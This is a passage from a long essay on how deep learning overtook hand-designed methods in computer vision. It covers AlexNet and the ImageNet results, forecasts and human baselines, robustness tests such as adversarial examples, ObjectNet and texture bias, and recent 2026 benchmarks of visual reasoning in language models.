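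Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected within days that people were still supplying knowledge, now by designing networks instead of features. Convolution is itself a human idea about images. The builders of the 2012 network likewise wrote that convolutional networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". In LeCun's object test, the support vector machine that worked on raw pixels had less knowledge of images built in than the convolutional network, and it made more than five times as many errors. Following the advice to build in as little as possible would have meant choosing the less accurate method.

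Sutton could reply that convolution was only a stage. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and let a network with hardly any built-in knowledge of images learn how the patches relate. The network did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million. This supports Sutton's lesson, but it also shows that the right amount of built-in knowledge depends on the amount of data. A researcher with 3,000 pictures and a three-year grant therefore had good reason to use SIFT.

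Vision researchers still disagree about which representations are hand-made and should be given up. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) argues that three-dimensional shape is not one of them, because it is a physical property that instruments can measure. The post adds that models trained on 3D data seem to need fewer examples, and compares 3D generators trained on fewer than a million objects with image generators trained on billions of pictures. The tasks are too different for that comparison to prove much, as the post partly concedes, but its distinction between a measurement and a theory of how to see is fair.

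A more serious weakness of the bitter lesson as a forecast is that it does not identify which general method will win, or when. In 1995, support vector machines looked like the more promising general learning method.

### Pioneers who doubt language models

Language models seem to be the clearest success yet for data and computing, but LeCun and Sutton both think the industry is on the wrong path. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative. He said in Seoul on October 12, 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can predict the physical world, according to a Chinese report of the talk, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He pointed out that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no car can drive itself everywhere.

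In his fullest recent account, in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. He compares the data in text with the data a child takes in through sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibers, each carrying about a byte per second, so the two eyes have delivered some 10^14 bytes. This is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need 400,000 years to read.

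The arithmetic is right, but it does not support the conclusion. Most of those bytes repeat what the eye saw a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up intelligent without them. Leading models train on images as well as text.

LeCun mainly argues that an intelligent system has to predict the results of its actions, and that language models can't. He wants a "world model", which takes the state of the world and a possible action and predicts what happens next. Some details can't be predicted. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, it will fall, but nobody can say in exactly which direction. His design, JEPA, therefore predicts only an abstract summary of the scene, which leaves such details out.

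This may well be a better way to train robots, but as a claim about what language models cannot learn, it has a poor record. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Models released within about a year answered the question correctly. In talks in 2023 he argued that errors must accumulate as a model writes. If each word has a 0.1% chance of sending the answer off course, an answer of 1,000 words stays on course 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 words almost never does. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But models can detect a mistake and start again, and they can use programs to check their work. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann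 hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the computer-checked proof is 17 million lines long.

LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he says the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. This means the Riemann proof doesn't contradict his view, but the exception covers a great deal of intellectual work. In October 2025 he forecast that language models would be obsolete within five years (The Financial News, 2025), and four of those years remain.

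In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton made a different complaint, that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said that they have no goal in the world, and so no standard for judging whether their output is right, and that they do not learn from surprises once they are in use. Patel replied that imitation could be a starting point for learning from experience, and that a model which had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

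Deep learning's proponents also disagreed about what Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" implies. Many people cite it as a reason to build larger language models. Sutton grants that these models use massive computing, but because they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The essay is consistent with both views, which is further evidence that it predicts little.

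Sutton has since narrowed his criticism. In a 2026 speech covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that discovery requires a way to test new ideas and keep the good ones, and that purely generative models lack one. But he named AlphaProof, a mathematics program, and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, among systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", because proofs can be checked and code can be run. Leading laboratories now train their language models extensively on tasks whose results can be checked in these ways, so the criticism no longer applies to much of what they build.

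Sutton's point about continual learning holds up better. A standard language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so what it works out in one conversation is lost unless something stores it as text. Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton told a Shanghai conference in July that general AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

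Both men were right about learning when most of their colleagues were wrong, so their views deserve a hearing, though both now have companies that depend on their being right again. LeCun also appeals to history. In a lecture at Brown University, he said that human-level AI is almost certainly harder than people think, because over 70 years "it's always been much harder than we thought" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That was true of the summer vision project and the neural networks of the 1980s, but not of image classification after 2012 or mathematics in 2026. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure, and woke up the next morning to the news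 of the proof.

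## How fast image classification advanced after 2012

In 2012, deep learning won the ImageNet challenge by a margin that changed vision researchers' minds. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto entered SuperVision, now known as AlexNet, which had a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, a Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. From 2010 to 2011, the winning error had fallen by only about two percentage points.

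### What was in the winning network

The network has eight layers with trainable weights. It takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has three color values. The first five layers are convolutional. The first slides 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across the picture in steps of four pixels, and the other four respond to patterns in the output of earlier layers. After the first, second and fifth layers, a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each small neighborhood, so the exact position of a feature matters less. In the last three layers, every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The final layer has 1,000 units, one per category, and produces the probabilities.

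Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games, each with 3 gigabytes of memory. The network was too big for one card, so he put half of its units on each, and the halves exchanged results only in certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs, or about 230 photographs a second. An ordinary processor would have needed about nine months, because graphics cards ran such networks roughly 50 times as fast.

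Few of the network's parts were new. Backpropagation, convolution and stacked layers date from the 1980s. Other neural networks had used units that turn negative sums into zero, and Dan Cireşan's group had already won contests with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards. Dropout was only a few months old and came from Hinton's own laboratory. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports how much some of the less usual design choices lowered the top-5 error. Using a second card to double the number of filters lowered it by 1.2 points, making neighboring filters compete lowered it by 1.2, and overlapping the pooling neighborhoods lowered it by 0.3. Even if these gains add up, they explain only 2.7 points of a lead of almost 11. Most of the lead came from applying, on a much larger scale, methods that others had already published.

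The 15.3% error rate slightly overstates the network's performance. It comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. When trained only on the contest's images, five networks averaged together had an error rate of 16.4%, and a single network had 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%, a lead of about ten percentage points. In ImageNet's later analysis, the Toronto entry did better on nearly all of the categories.

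### The workshop in Florence

The organizers presented the results at a workshop in October 2012. The schedule in their slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), puts the Toronto team last, with 25 minutes to speak and half an hour of discussion afterwards. A slide near the end lists the winning method, convolutional networks, as the latest of three "promising techniques", just below Fisher vectors for 2011, though the organizers may have privately seen it differently. The next slide raises the question of whether to hold the contest again in 2013.

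Jitendra Malik, who was in the audience, recalled that everyone was impressed. He said people debated whether the success would extend to other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene, and whether other groups could repeat it.

The anonymous vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembers more of a commotion. In this account, leading figures in the field protested that the result was impossible, and someone asked whether the network would give the same answer if the image moved. LeCun answered for Krizhevsky from the back of the room. Fei-Fei Li then asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. "Nope, they're exactly the same and we won all the competitions with them!" he replied. The designs were roughly the same, but Krizhevsky's network was larger.

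The researcher was speaking in March 2018, more than five years after the workshop, and got several numbers wrong. They gave slightly high error rates for the other teams, put the winning error at 17% instead of the published 15.3%, and put the network's size at 100 million parameters instead of the published 60 million. The 17% may come from the Toronto paper, which reports exactly that error on the 2010 test images. The remembered lead of ten points is about right.

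### Could others repeat it?

Other researchers repeated the result in the next contest. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists an entry by Yangqing Jia, Jeff Donahue and Trevor Darrell at Berkeley, who rebuilt the Toronto network and released their code. Their single network had an error of 19.2%, one point worse than the original. They blamed the difference on leaving out a step that randomly alters the colors of the training images. Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai won with 11.2%. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, had 13.6%, which would have won easily the year before.

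The best entry that described its approach as traditional had an error of 22.4%, and 34 entries did better, though teams could submit more than one. This was a large change from 2012, when only the Toronto team had an error below 26%.

The method now worked for people other than its inventors, but it still took skill, and copying the design did not guarantee success. A team from the telephone company Orange and a Beijing university trained a network with much the same layers for a week and got an error of 25.2%, hardly better than the hand-designed features of 2012. One of the networks from Saint Petersburg State University had an error of 99.5%, the same as random guessing.

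### Did it work on other tasks?

There was some evidence on this even at the workshop. According to ImageNet, the Toronto team also won the contest's second task, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. Its error was 33.5%, against 50.0% for the next team. But that task had only one correct label per photograph. The doubters were more interested in object detection, finding every object of certain kinds in a photograph and drawing a box around each one.

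Detection has a stricter measure of success. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) counts a program's box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the program's box is 30 pixels too far to the right, they share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, a ratio of 0.54, so the box counts. If it is 40 pixels off, the ratio is 0.43 and the box does not count.

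The first detection results seemed to justify the doubts. ImageNet held its first detection contest in 2013, with 200 categories, and scored entries by mean average precision, the measure PASCAL VOC used. A team from Amsterdam won with 22.6%. An entry that used only hand-designed features scored 19.6%, slightly ahead of the best entry that relied on a convolutional network to find the objects, at 19.4%. A team from Toronto scored only 11.5%.

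Later that year, Ross Girshick, Donahue, Darrell and Malik released a method called R-CNN, so one of the best-known skeptics helped to run the decisive test himself. R-CNN works in four steps:

- An older vision program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
- R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size and runs it through a network like the one that won in 2012.
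- It takes the 4,096 numbers from the layer just before the category outputs, and a linear support vector machine for each category scores them.
- Where several high-scoring boxes for the same category overlap heavily, it keeps only the best one.

PASCAL VOC had far too few pictures to train such a network from scratch. Girshick and his colleagues therefore trained it first on ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled photographs and then on PASCAL. On the 2010 PASCAL test, R-CNN reached 53.7%. An earlier method that found regions in the same way but described each one with visual words reached 35.1%, so most of the difference must come from the learned features.

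This result mattered more for the dispute than another good ImageNet score would have. It came on a test the field respected, which was the condition Malik had once set for Hinton. It also largely removed the objection that neural networks need more data than most tasks can supply, because features learned from one huge collection were useful for tasks with only a few thousand pictures. R-CNN also kept a good deal of earlier vision research, including region proposals and support vector machines. Scores in the ImageNet detection contest then rose quickly. Park and colleagues give the best result as 23% in 2013, 44% in 2014, 62% in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017.

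### The winning errors, and a forecast from 2011

The table below compares the winning top-5 errors with a simple forecast. The forecast extends a straight line through the two results available at the end of 2011, 28% and 26%, so it falls by two points a year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives ImageNet's 2014 results, quoting the organizers' paper.

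| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Straight-line forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | | ImageNet |
| 2011 | Xerox | 26% | | Park and colleagues |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 15.3% | 24% | ImageNet |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.2% | 22% | ImageNet |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 20% | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | 18% | ImageNet |
| 2016 | A research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security | 3.0% | 16% | ImageNet |
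| 2017 | Momenta and University of Oxford | 2.3% | 14% | ImageNet |

The organizers' chart shows error rates of 16% for 2012 and 12% for 2013, which match the best entries that used no outside training data. The test images also changed in the early years, so small differences between those years mean little. The same network design had an error rate of 17.0% on the 2010 images and 18.2% on the 2012 images.

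The straight-line forecast for 2017 is about six times the actual error. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even a fall of 2.5 points a year would have given 11%. Assuming that the error falls by a constant percentage each year would have made the forecast worse. The error fell by about 7% between the first two contests, and at that rate it would still have been about 17% in 2017.

The line was nevertheless a decent forecast for hand-designed features. It gives an error rate of 22% for 2013, and the best traditional entry that year had 22.4%. The mistake in extending the trend was to assume that everyone would keep using those features. Two years of contest results could not have shown that a different method was about to take over, but there was evidence for it in speech recognition and traffic sign recognition.

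After 2012 the gains came largely from deeper networks. Google's winning network of 2014 had 22 layers, and Microsoft's of 2015 had up to 152. Simply adding layers had not worked. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers made more mistakes than one with 20, even on its own training images. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training images. In principle, the extra layers could have copied their input without doing harm, but training failed to find weights that did so. He's group added shortcuts that carry the input of a few layers around them and add it to their output. Layers with nothing useful to contribute then only need to output zero, which is much easier to learn than copying their input.

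So the old worry that training might miss good solutions was partly right. But the obstacle was practical, and researchers had a way around it within about three years of the Toronto result.

The gains in percentage points shrank toward the end because little error was left to remove. But the winning error rate still fell by about a quarter between 2016 and 2017, the contest's final year.

### Karpathy's forecasts

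Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student and later the head of AI at Tesla, made an unusually clear forecast about image classification in April 2011. *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) describes how he tested how well a person would do on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. He wrote a program that showed him one picture at a time to label. He labeled 400 pictures and got about 94% right, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. Sometimes he recognized a distinctive part, such as a cat's ears, and at other times he relied on the colors and general look of the scene.

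The best program at the time got about 80% right. Adam Coates and colleagues had built it by sorting small patches of the pictures into 4,000 groups, describing each picture by how its patches resembled those groups, and training a simple classifier on the descriptions. With 1,600 groups, it got 77%. Using two and a half times as many groups had added only three points, so the method seemed close to its limit.

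Karpathy expected it would be hard to go above 80%, but thought improvements up to about 85–90% might be possible, "depending on how wrong I am about the lack of training data". He thought the 50,000 training pictures were too few. A bird in the test set could be large or small, at any angle and in any pose, and sometimes only part of it was visible. He looked up the most similar training pictures in several ways and concluded that the training set did not cover all the variation in the test set.

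The 2012 Toronto paper mentions that a small four-layer convolutional network got 89% on CIFAR-10, close to the top of Karpathy's range. In 2015 he added a note to his post that the best result was now 95% and that his prediction was "way off". He had expected the error rate to fall from 20% to between 10% and 15%, and it fell to 5%, about the same as his own. The training set still had 50,000 pictures, so the limit he had attributed to the data came from the methods he knew.

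Karpathy's forecast is easier to check than most from that time because he gave numbers and a reason, and later left the mistake in place. It is only one case, but he was a young researcher in the field with no apparent reason to want neural networks to fail.

Karpathy made his next, vaguer forecast on October 22, 2012, within two weeks of the workshop in Florence, in a post called "The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away". The post discusses a photograph in which President Obama secretly presses a foot on the scale while another man weighs himself, and people nearby laugh. To get the joke, a viewer has to know that the foot raises the reading and that the man on the scale has not noticed.

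The ImageNet result did not contradict Karpathy's post, since a program can pick one label out of 1,000 without understanding a prank. In 2017, as the contest came to an end, Li and Deng still used a similar scene in their talk *Where have we been?* as an example of what lay ahead. But in 2023 OpenAI showed GPT-4 explaining the joke in a photograph of a phone with an oversized, outdated plug. Karpathy gave no date, so nobody can score "really, really far away" as right or wrong, but eleven years is a short time for something a specialist found so distant.

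### The human score

Karpathy also supplied the usual benchmark for "human-level" performance on ImageNet, his own top-5 error of 5.1%. In 2014 he practiced on several hundred images and then labeled 1,500 from the test set, choosing up to five of the 1,000 categories for each. GoogLeNet, Google's winning network that year, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. A second person, who practiced less and labeled only 258 images, had an error of about 12%.

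The person and the network tended to fail on different pictures. Li and Deng list the main causes of human error as trouble with fine distinctions, not knowing that a category exists, and too few training examples. The categories include 120 dog breeds, and few people can tell them all apart. GoogLeNet had more trouble than the person with small or thin objects, photographs with color filters, and abstract depictions such as drawings. A network could therefore make fewer mistakes than a person without recognizing objects the way people do.

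With 1,500 images, the margin of error on Karpathy's score is about 1.1 points, so his true error rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. In February 2015 Google researchers reported 4.8% and wrote that they had exceeded the accuracy of human raters, but their error rate was only 0.3 points below Karpathy's, well within the margin of error. Microsoft's 3.6% later that year was clearly better than his. Karpathy's optimistic estimate for a person who made no silly mistakes was about 3%, which the winning entry matched in 2016. He wrote that he "did not expect to see such rapid progress".

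AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, used Karpathy's score to estimate how long machines took to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. To set the untrained level, five people tried the task without training. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, or an error of 19%. The winning program passed that median in 2012 and Karpathy's score in 2015, so the crossing took three years. AI Impacts adds that machines had needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, counting from LeCun's digit network of 1998.

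The 14-year figure depends on an arbitrary starting point, because the 1998 network read digits and nobody tested it on anything like ImageNet. The three-year figure is more reliable, though the five people were the researchers themselves and a few friends, and they had unlimited time. The weakest of them had an error of 26%, the same as the winning program of 2011. If the human range runs from that person to the 3% error of Karpathy's ideal labeler, machines crossed it in five years instead of three. On either count, programs went from about as good as a casual amateur to better than a trained person in at most five years.

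The xkcd comic about the bird appeared on September 24, 2014, three weeks after Karpathy posted his account of competing against GoogLeNet. By then the contest had included 59 categories of bird for at least two years. According to Deng and colleagues, the flamingo was one of the ten easiest categories in 2012, with an average error of 2.3%, while the ladle was the hardest, at 88%.

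## Whether high scores meant that machines could recognize objects

By 2015 the best neural networks made fewer mistakes on ImageNet's test images than a trained person did. A skeptic could accept this and still deny that the networks had learned to recognize objects, because a program can do well on a benchmark by using a method that fails outside it.

Yuille and Liu, vision researchers who used deep networks themselves, thought the ImageNet results had rightly impressed the field. But in *Deep Nets* (2018), they questioned whether high scores meant that machines could recognize objects, because a scene can vary in so many ways. In a computer-generated room, one network's score for detecting a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 (the maximum) depending on the viewpoint. In another test, someone pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, and the network mistook the monkey for a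 person and the guitar for a bird. Guitars usually appear with people, and colorful things in a jungle are often birds.

No collection of photographs can cover all such combinations. If an object can be in any of 4 rooms, seen from any of 3 viewpoints and turned in any of 50 ways, there are 600 possible pictures. A second object that can also be turned in 50 ways makes 30,000, and a third makes 1.5 million. Test images from the same source as the training images mostly leave out the same combinations, so a high score on them can't show how well a network would recognize objects in the missing ones. Researchers could check this by changing pictures in ways that make little difference to people.

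### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the most startling failure. Ordinary training keeps the picture fixed and adjusts the weights until the answer is right. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the pixels until the answer was wrong. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that minimizes

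c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network gives the label l, and c is the weight given to the size of the change. The altered pictures are called adversarial examples.

For every picture it tried, the team found a small change that made the network mislabel it. For AlexNet, the average change to a pixel was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph. People could hardly see any difference, but AlexNet labeled all the altered pictures in the paper "ostrich". Random noise caused far fewer errors. A classifier that got none of the deliberately altered handwritten digits right still got 51% right when random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable.

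*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the problem to the way small changes add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds the results. If every number changes by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by about 10.5. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 0.03.

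The same arithmetic applies to much simpler programs. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier of digits was as easy to fool as a network with two hidden layers. Adversarial examples were therefore a poor argument for going back to older methods. Goodfellow and colleagues still concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They had good evidence that networks don't see as people do. But someone has to compute adversarial changes on purpose, so they are weak evidence of how well a network labels ordinary photographs.

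Defenses have improved slowly. The usual defense is to train the network on adversarial examples. One standard test lets an attacker change every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 levels out of 255. The best accuracy under attack rose from about 45% in 2017 to about 74% in 2024, while networks got well over 95% of the unaltered pictures right. Forecasters in a 2021 contest had to predict the accuracy under attack. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses it in theory, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) addresses it in newer models trained on images and text.

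### New photographs from the same source

A more ordinary worry was that some of the progress might have been luck with particular test images. For years, hundreds of teams had tested on the same images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and kept whatever methods raised their scores.

To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected about 2,000 new pictures from the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The new pictures closely matched the originals, even in the large share of stealth bombers among the airplanes. The accuracy of widely used networks fell from about 93% on the original pictures to about 85% on the new ones, and the accuracy of the best network fell from 97% to 93%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet with 10,000 new photographs from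 Flickr. The table gives the share of photographs that some of the programs got right on their first guess.

| Program | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a weak version) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Microsoft's 152-layer network, 2015 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Best network tested, 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every program did worse on the new photographs, but the ranking hardly changed. The best network led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones. That lead should have shrunk if the gains had come from luck with the old photographs, so the progress was real. However, the scores overstated how well any given network would do on new photographs. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

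The researchers thought accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. Online workers had checked whether each photograph showed the object it was supposed to. Networks scored 2 points higher than on the original test when the researchers used only the photographs with the most agreement among workers, but 12 points lower when they matched the original test's level of agreement.

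In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in this matching. With only about ten workers per photograph, an unclear picture that 60% of people would accept might get eight votes out of ten by luck. Many of the candidates were unclear, so the photographs that seemed to match the originals were on average harder. After Engstrom's team corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained. This makes the networks look better than the first reports suggested. But in a check on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new pictures that the networks most often got wrong.

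### ObjectNet

People tend to post photographs of chairs standing upright in a dining room, not lying on their side in a bathroom. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) therefore paid online workers to photograph household objects in positions chosen at random. An app showed each worker which room to use, where to hold the phone and how to turn the object. The team checked nearly 96,000 photographs and kept 50,000, which covered 313 kinds of objects.

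ImageNet has 113 of these categories. Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on them than on ImageNet's own photographs, even though most of the objects were in the middle of the picture with nothing in front of them. Pinto and his colleagues had found the same weakness in Caltech101 in 2008, and it persisted in ImageNet even though ImageNet was more than a hundred times larger.

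In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that many of the photographs show several objects but have only one label. Borji drew boxes around the labeled objects in 18,574 photographs and ran networks on the boxed parts alone. Accuracy rose from 27% to 70% on bananas and by 20 to 30 points overall. Even on generous assumptions, accuracy remained at least 15 points below that on ImageNet. Some labels were wrong, and some objects were extremely hard for a person to make out. The original drop was therefore partly, but not mainly, an artifact of the test.

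### Shape or texture

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks classify objects by shape or by texture. They used a program to repaint one picture in the texture of another, making, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For a standard 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the figure was 22%, so it usually labeled such a cat an elephant.

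The same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed that such local detail was enough to do about as well on ImageNet as AlexNet had. Their network looks at patches of 17 by 17 pixels and ignores how the patches are arranged. This is close to the old method of counting visual words, except that the network learned the words. AlexNet may have used more than patches, but its score alone could not prove it, since a network with no information about an object's overall shape could match that score.

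The preference for texture came mainly from the training pictures. Geirhos's team retrained the 50-layer network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. The network then chose the shape 81% of the time. The original network had relied on texture because texture was enough to do well on ImageNet.

### Errors in the labels

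Some of ImageNet's faults made networks look worse than they were. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues had people check the labels of its validation images, which researchers usually use to compare networks. They allowed each image to have several correct answers. The original label was among these only about 90% of the time. The best networks of that year gave a correct answer very slightly more often than the original labels did.

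By then, a higher score on the old labels could mean only that a network had learned the habits of the people who chose them. In 2022, Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a leading network's remaining mistakes and judged that nearly half were not mistakes. About 40% of the answers they reviewed were still obviously wrong to a human, so bad labels explained only some of the errors. But the labels were too unreliable to show whether a person or a network was ahead by one percentage point.

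### What more varied training data changed

In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for matching pictures and captions closer together and the lists for mismatched ones further apart. To classify a picture, researchers write a phrase such as "a photo of a banana" for each category and choose the phrase whose list is closest to the picture's. CLIP can therefore sort ImageNet's photographs into categories without training on ImageNet.

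CLIP got 76.2% of ImageNet's photographs right on its first guess, exactly as many as a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet itself. On other pictures of the same kinds of objects, the two were far apart:

| Test pictures | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
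| Paintings, toys, embroidery and the like | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs chosen because standard networks fail on them | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Two programs with the same ImageNet score differed by 40 points on ObjectNet, so the skeptics were right that ImageNet accuracy alone was a poor measure of the general ability to recognize objects. But CLIP, the program that did better, was also a deep network, so the improvement did not require abandoning deep learning. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues compared possible causes of CLIP's gains and credited mainly the variety of its training pictures. They found that the captions contributed little or nothing.

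The gap has since narrowed further. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intermediate version of its image-text model scored 83.3% on ImageNet, 77.8% on the new photographs and 85.8% on ObjectNet. The best network of 2018 had almost the same ImageNet score but got only 72.2% on the new photographs. The ObjectNet figure may be slightly too high, because the model probably had to choose only among the shared categories instead of all 1,000. Even so, little is left of a drop that had been 40 points or more. The preference for texture has also weakened. In 2023, a Google network with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time.

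Errors on objects seen from odd angles were harder to fix. In a test in *Objaverse* (2022), a small version of CLIP correctly named 21.4% of computer-generated objects from a random angle, and 43.9% from at least one of the angles tested. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reported that removing the background made most networks worse at recognizing objects in odd poses but made the best ones better, so the best networks no longer relied on the background.

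Varied training data accounts for most of the improvement, which gives skeptics some support. A training set of billions of pictures can include many views that were once unusual, and Yuille and Liu suspected that deep networks work like a dictionary of templates, which can't go much beyond the patterns in the training set. But ObjectNet's photographs show random combinations of object, room and angle in strangers' homes, and most of those combinations can't have been in a training set. A program that only looked up stored views should not get 86% of the photographs right.

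### Questions that people find easy

Once object naming was largely solved, researchers turned to other questions about pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models, most released that autumn, on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

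The questions come in groups of four close variants. A model passes a group only if it answers each variant correctly four times out of four, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models passed 86% of groups on average. Pass rates are inevitably somewhat lower than accuracy on single answers. If errors were independent, a model that gave the right answer 98% of the time would pass only 72% of groups.

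The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92% of the groups, well above what it would have passed if its errors were independent. Its scores imply that it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and almost always got the others right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to solve a problem, because they solve at least one variant in nearly every group. This seems too generous to GPT-6.2 Astra, because a model that fails the same question on every attempt is missing an ability rather than making occasional mistakes.

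Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The figure is approximate because the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the 18, sort the answers, but a second model gave nearly the same share. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or counted wrongly. Perception mistakes were so common partly because 58% of the questions included pictures. But longer reasoning also helped little with pictures. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and by only 3 on vision. The vision questions were the hardest for the models, although people found them the easiest.

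We can't use these figures to estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The questions also weren't trivial for people. Individual testers correctly answered 91% of the ones they tried, a lower score than the best models got.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) filtered its questions more strictly. It kept 2,876 questions about pictures that three people had all answered correctly, and then removed those that were too easy for models. GPT-6 Astra, which got 97% on a single try in Humanity's First Exam, solved only 66% of these even with three tries. On counting questions it scored 27.5%, the best result of the eight models tested. The gap between 97% and 66% shows how much a model's score on "easy" questions depends on which ones researchers remove.

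Models also still lose accuracy when a task moves outside its usual range. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws and paper folding. GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% right on the standard versions and 80.6% on versions outside that range, while Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 48.7%.

### Which doubts held up

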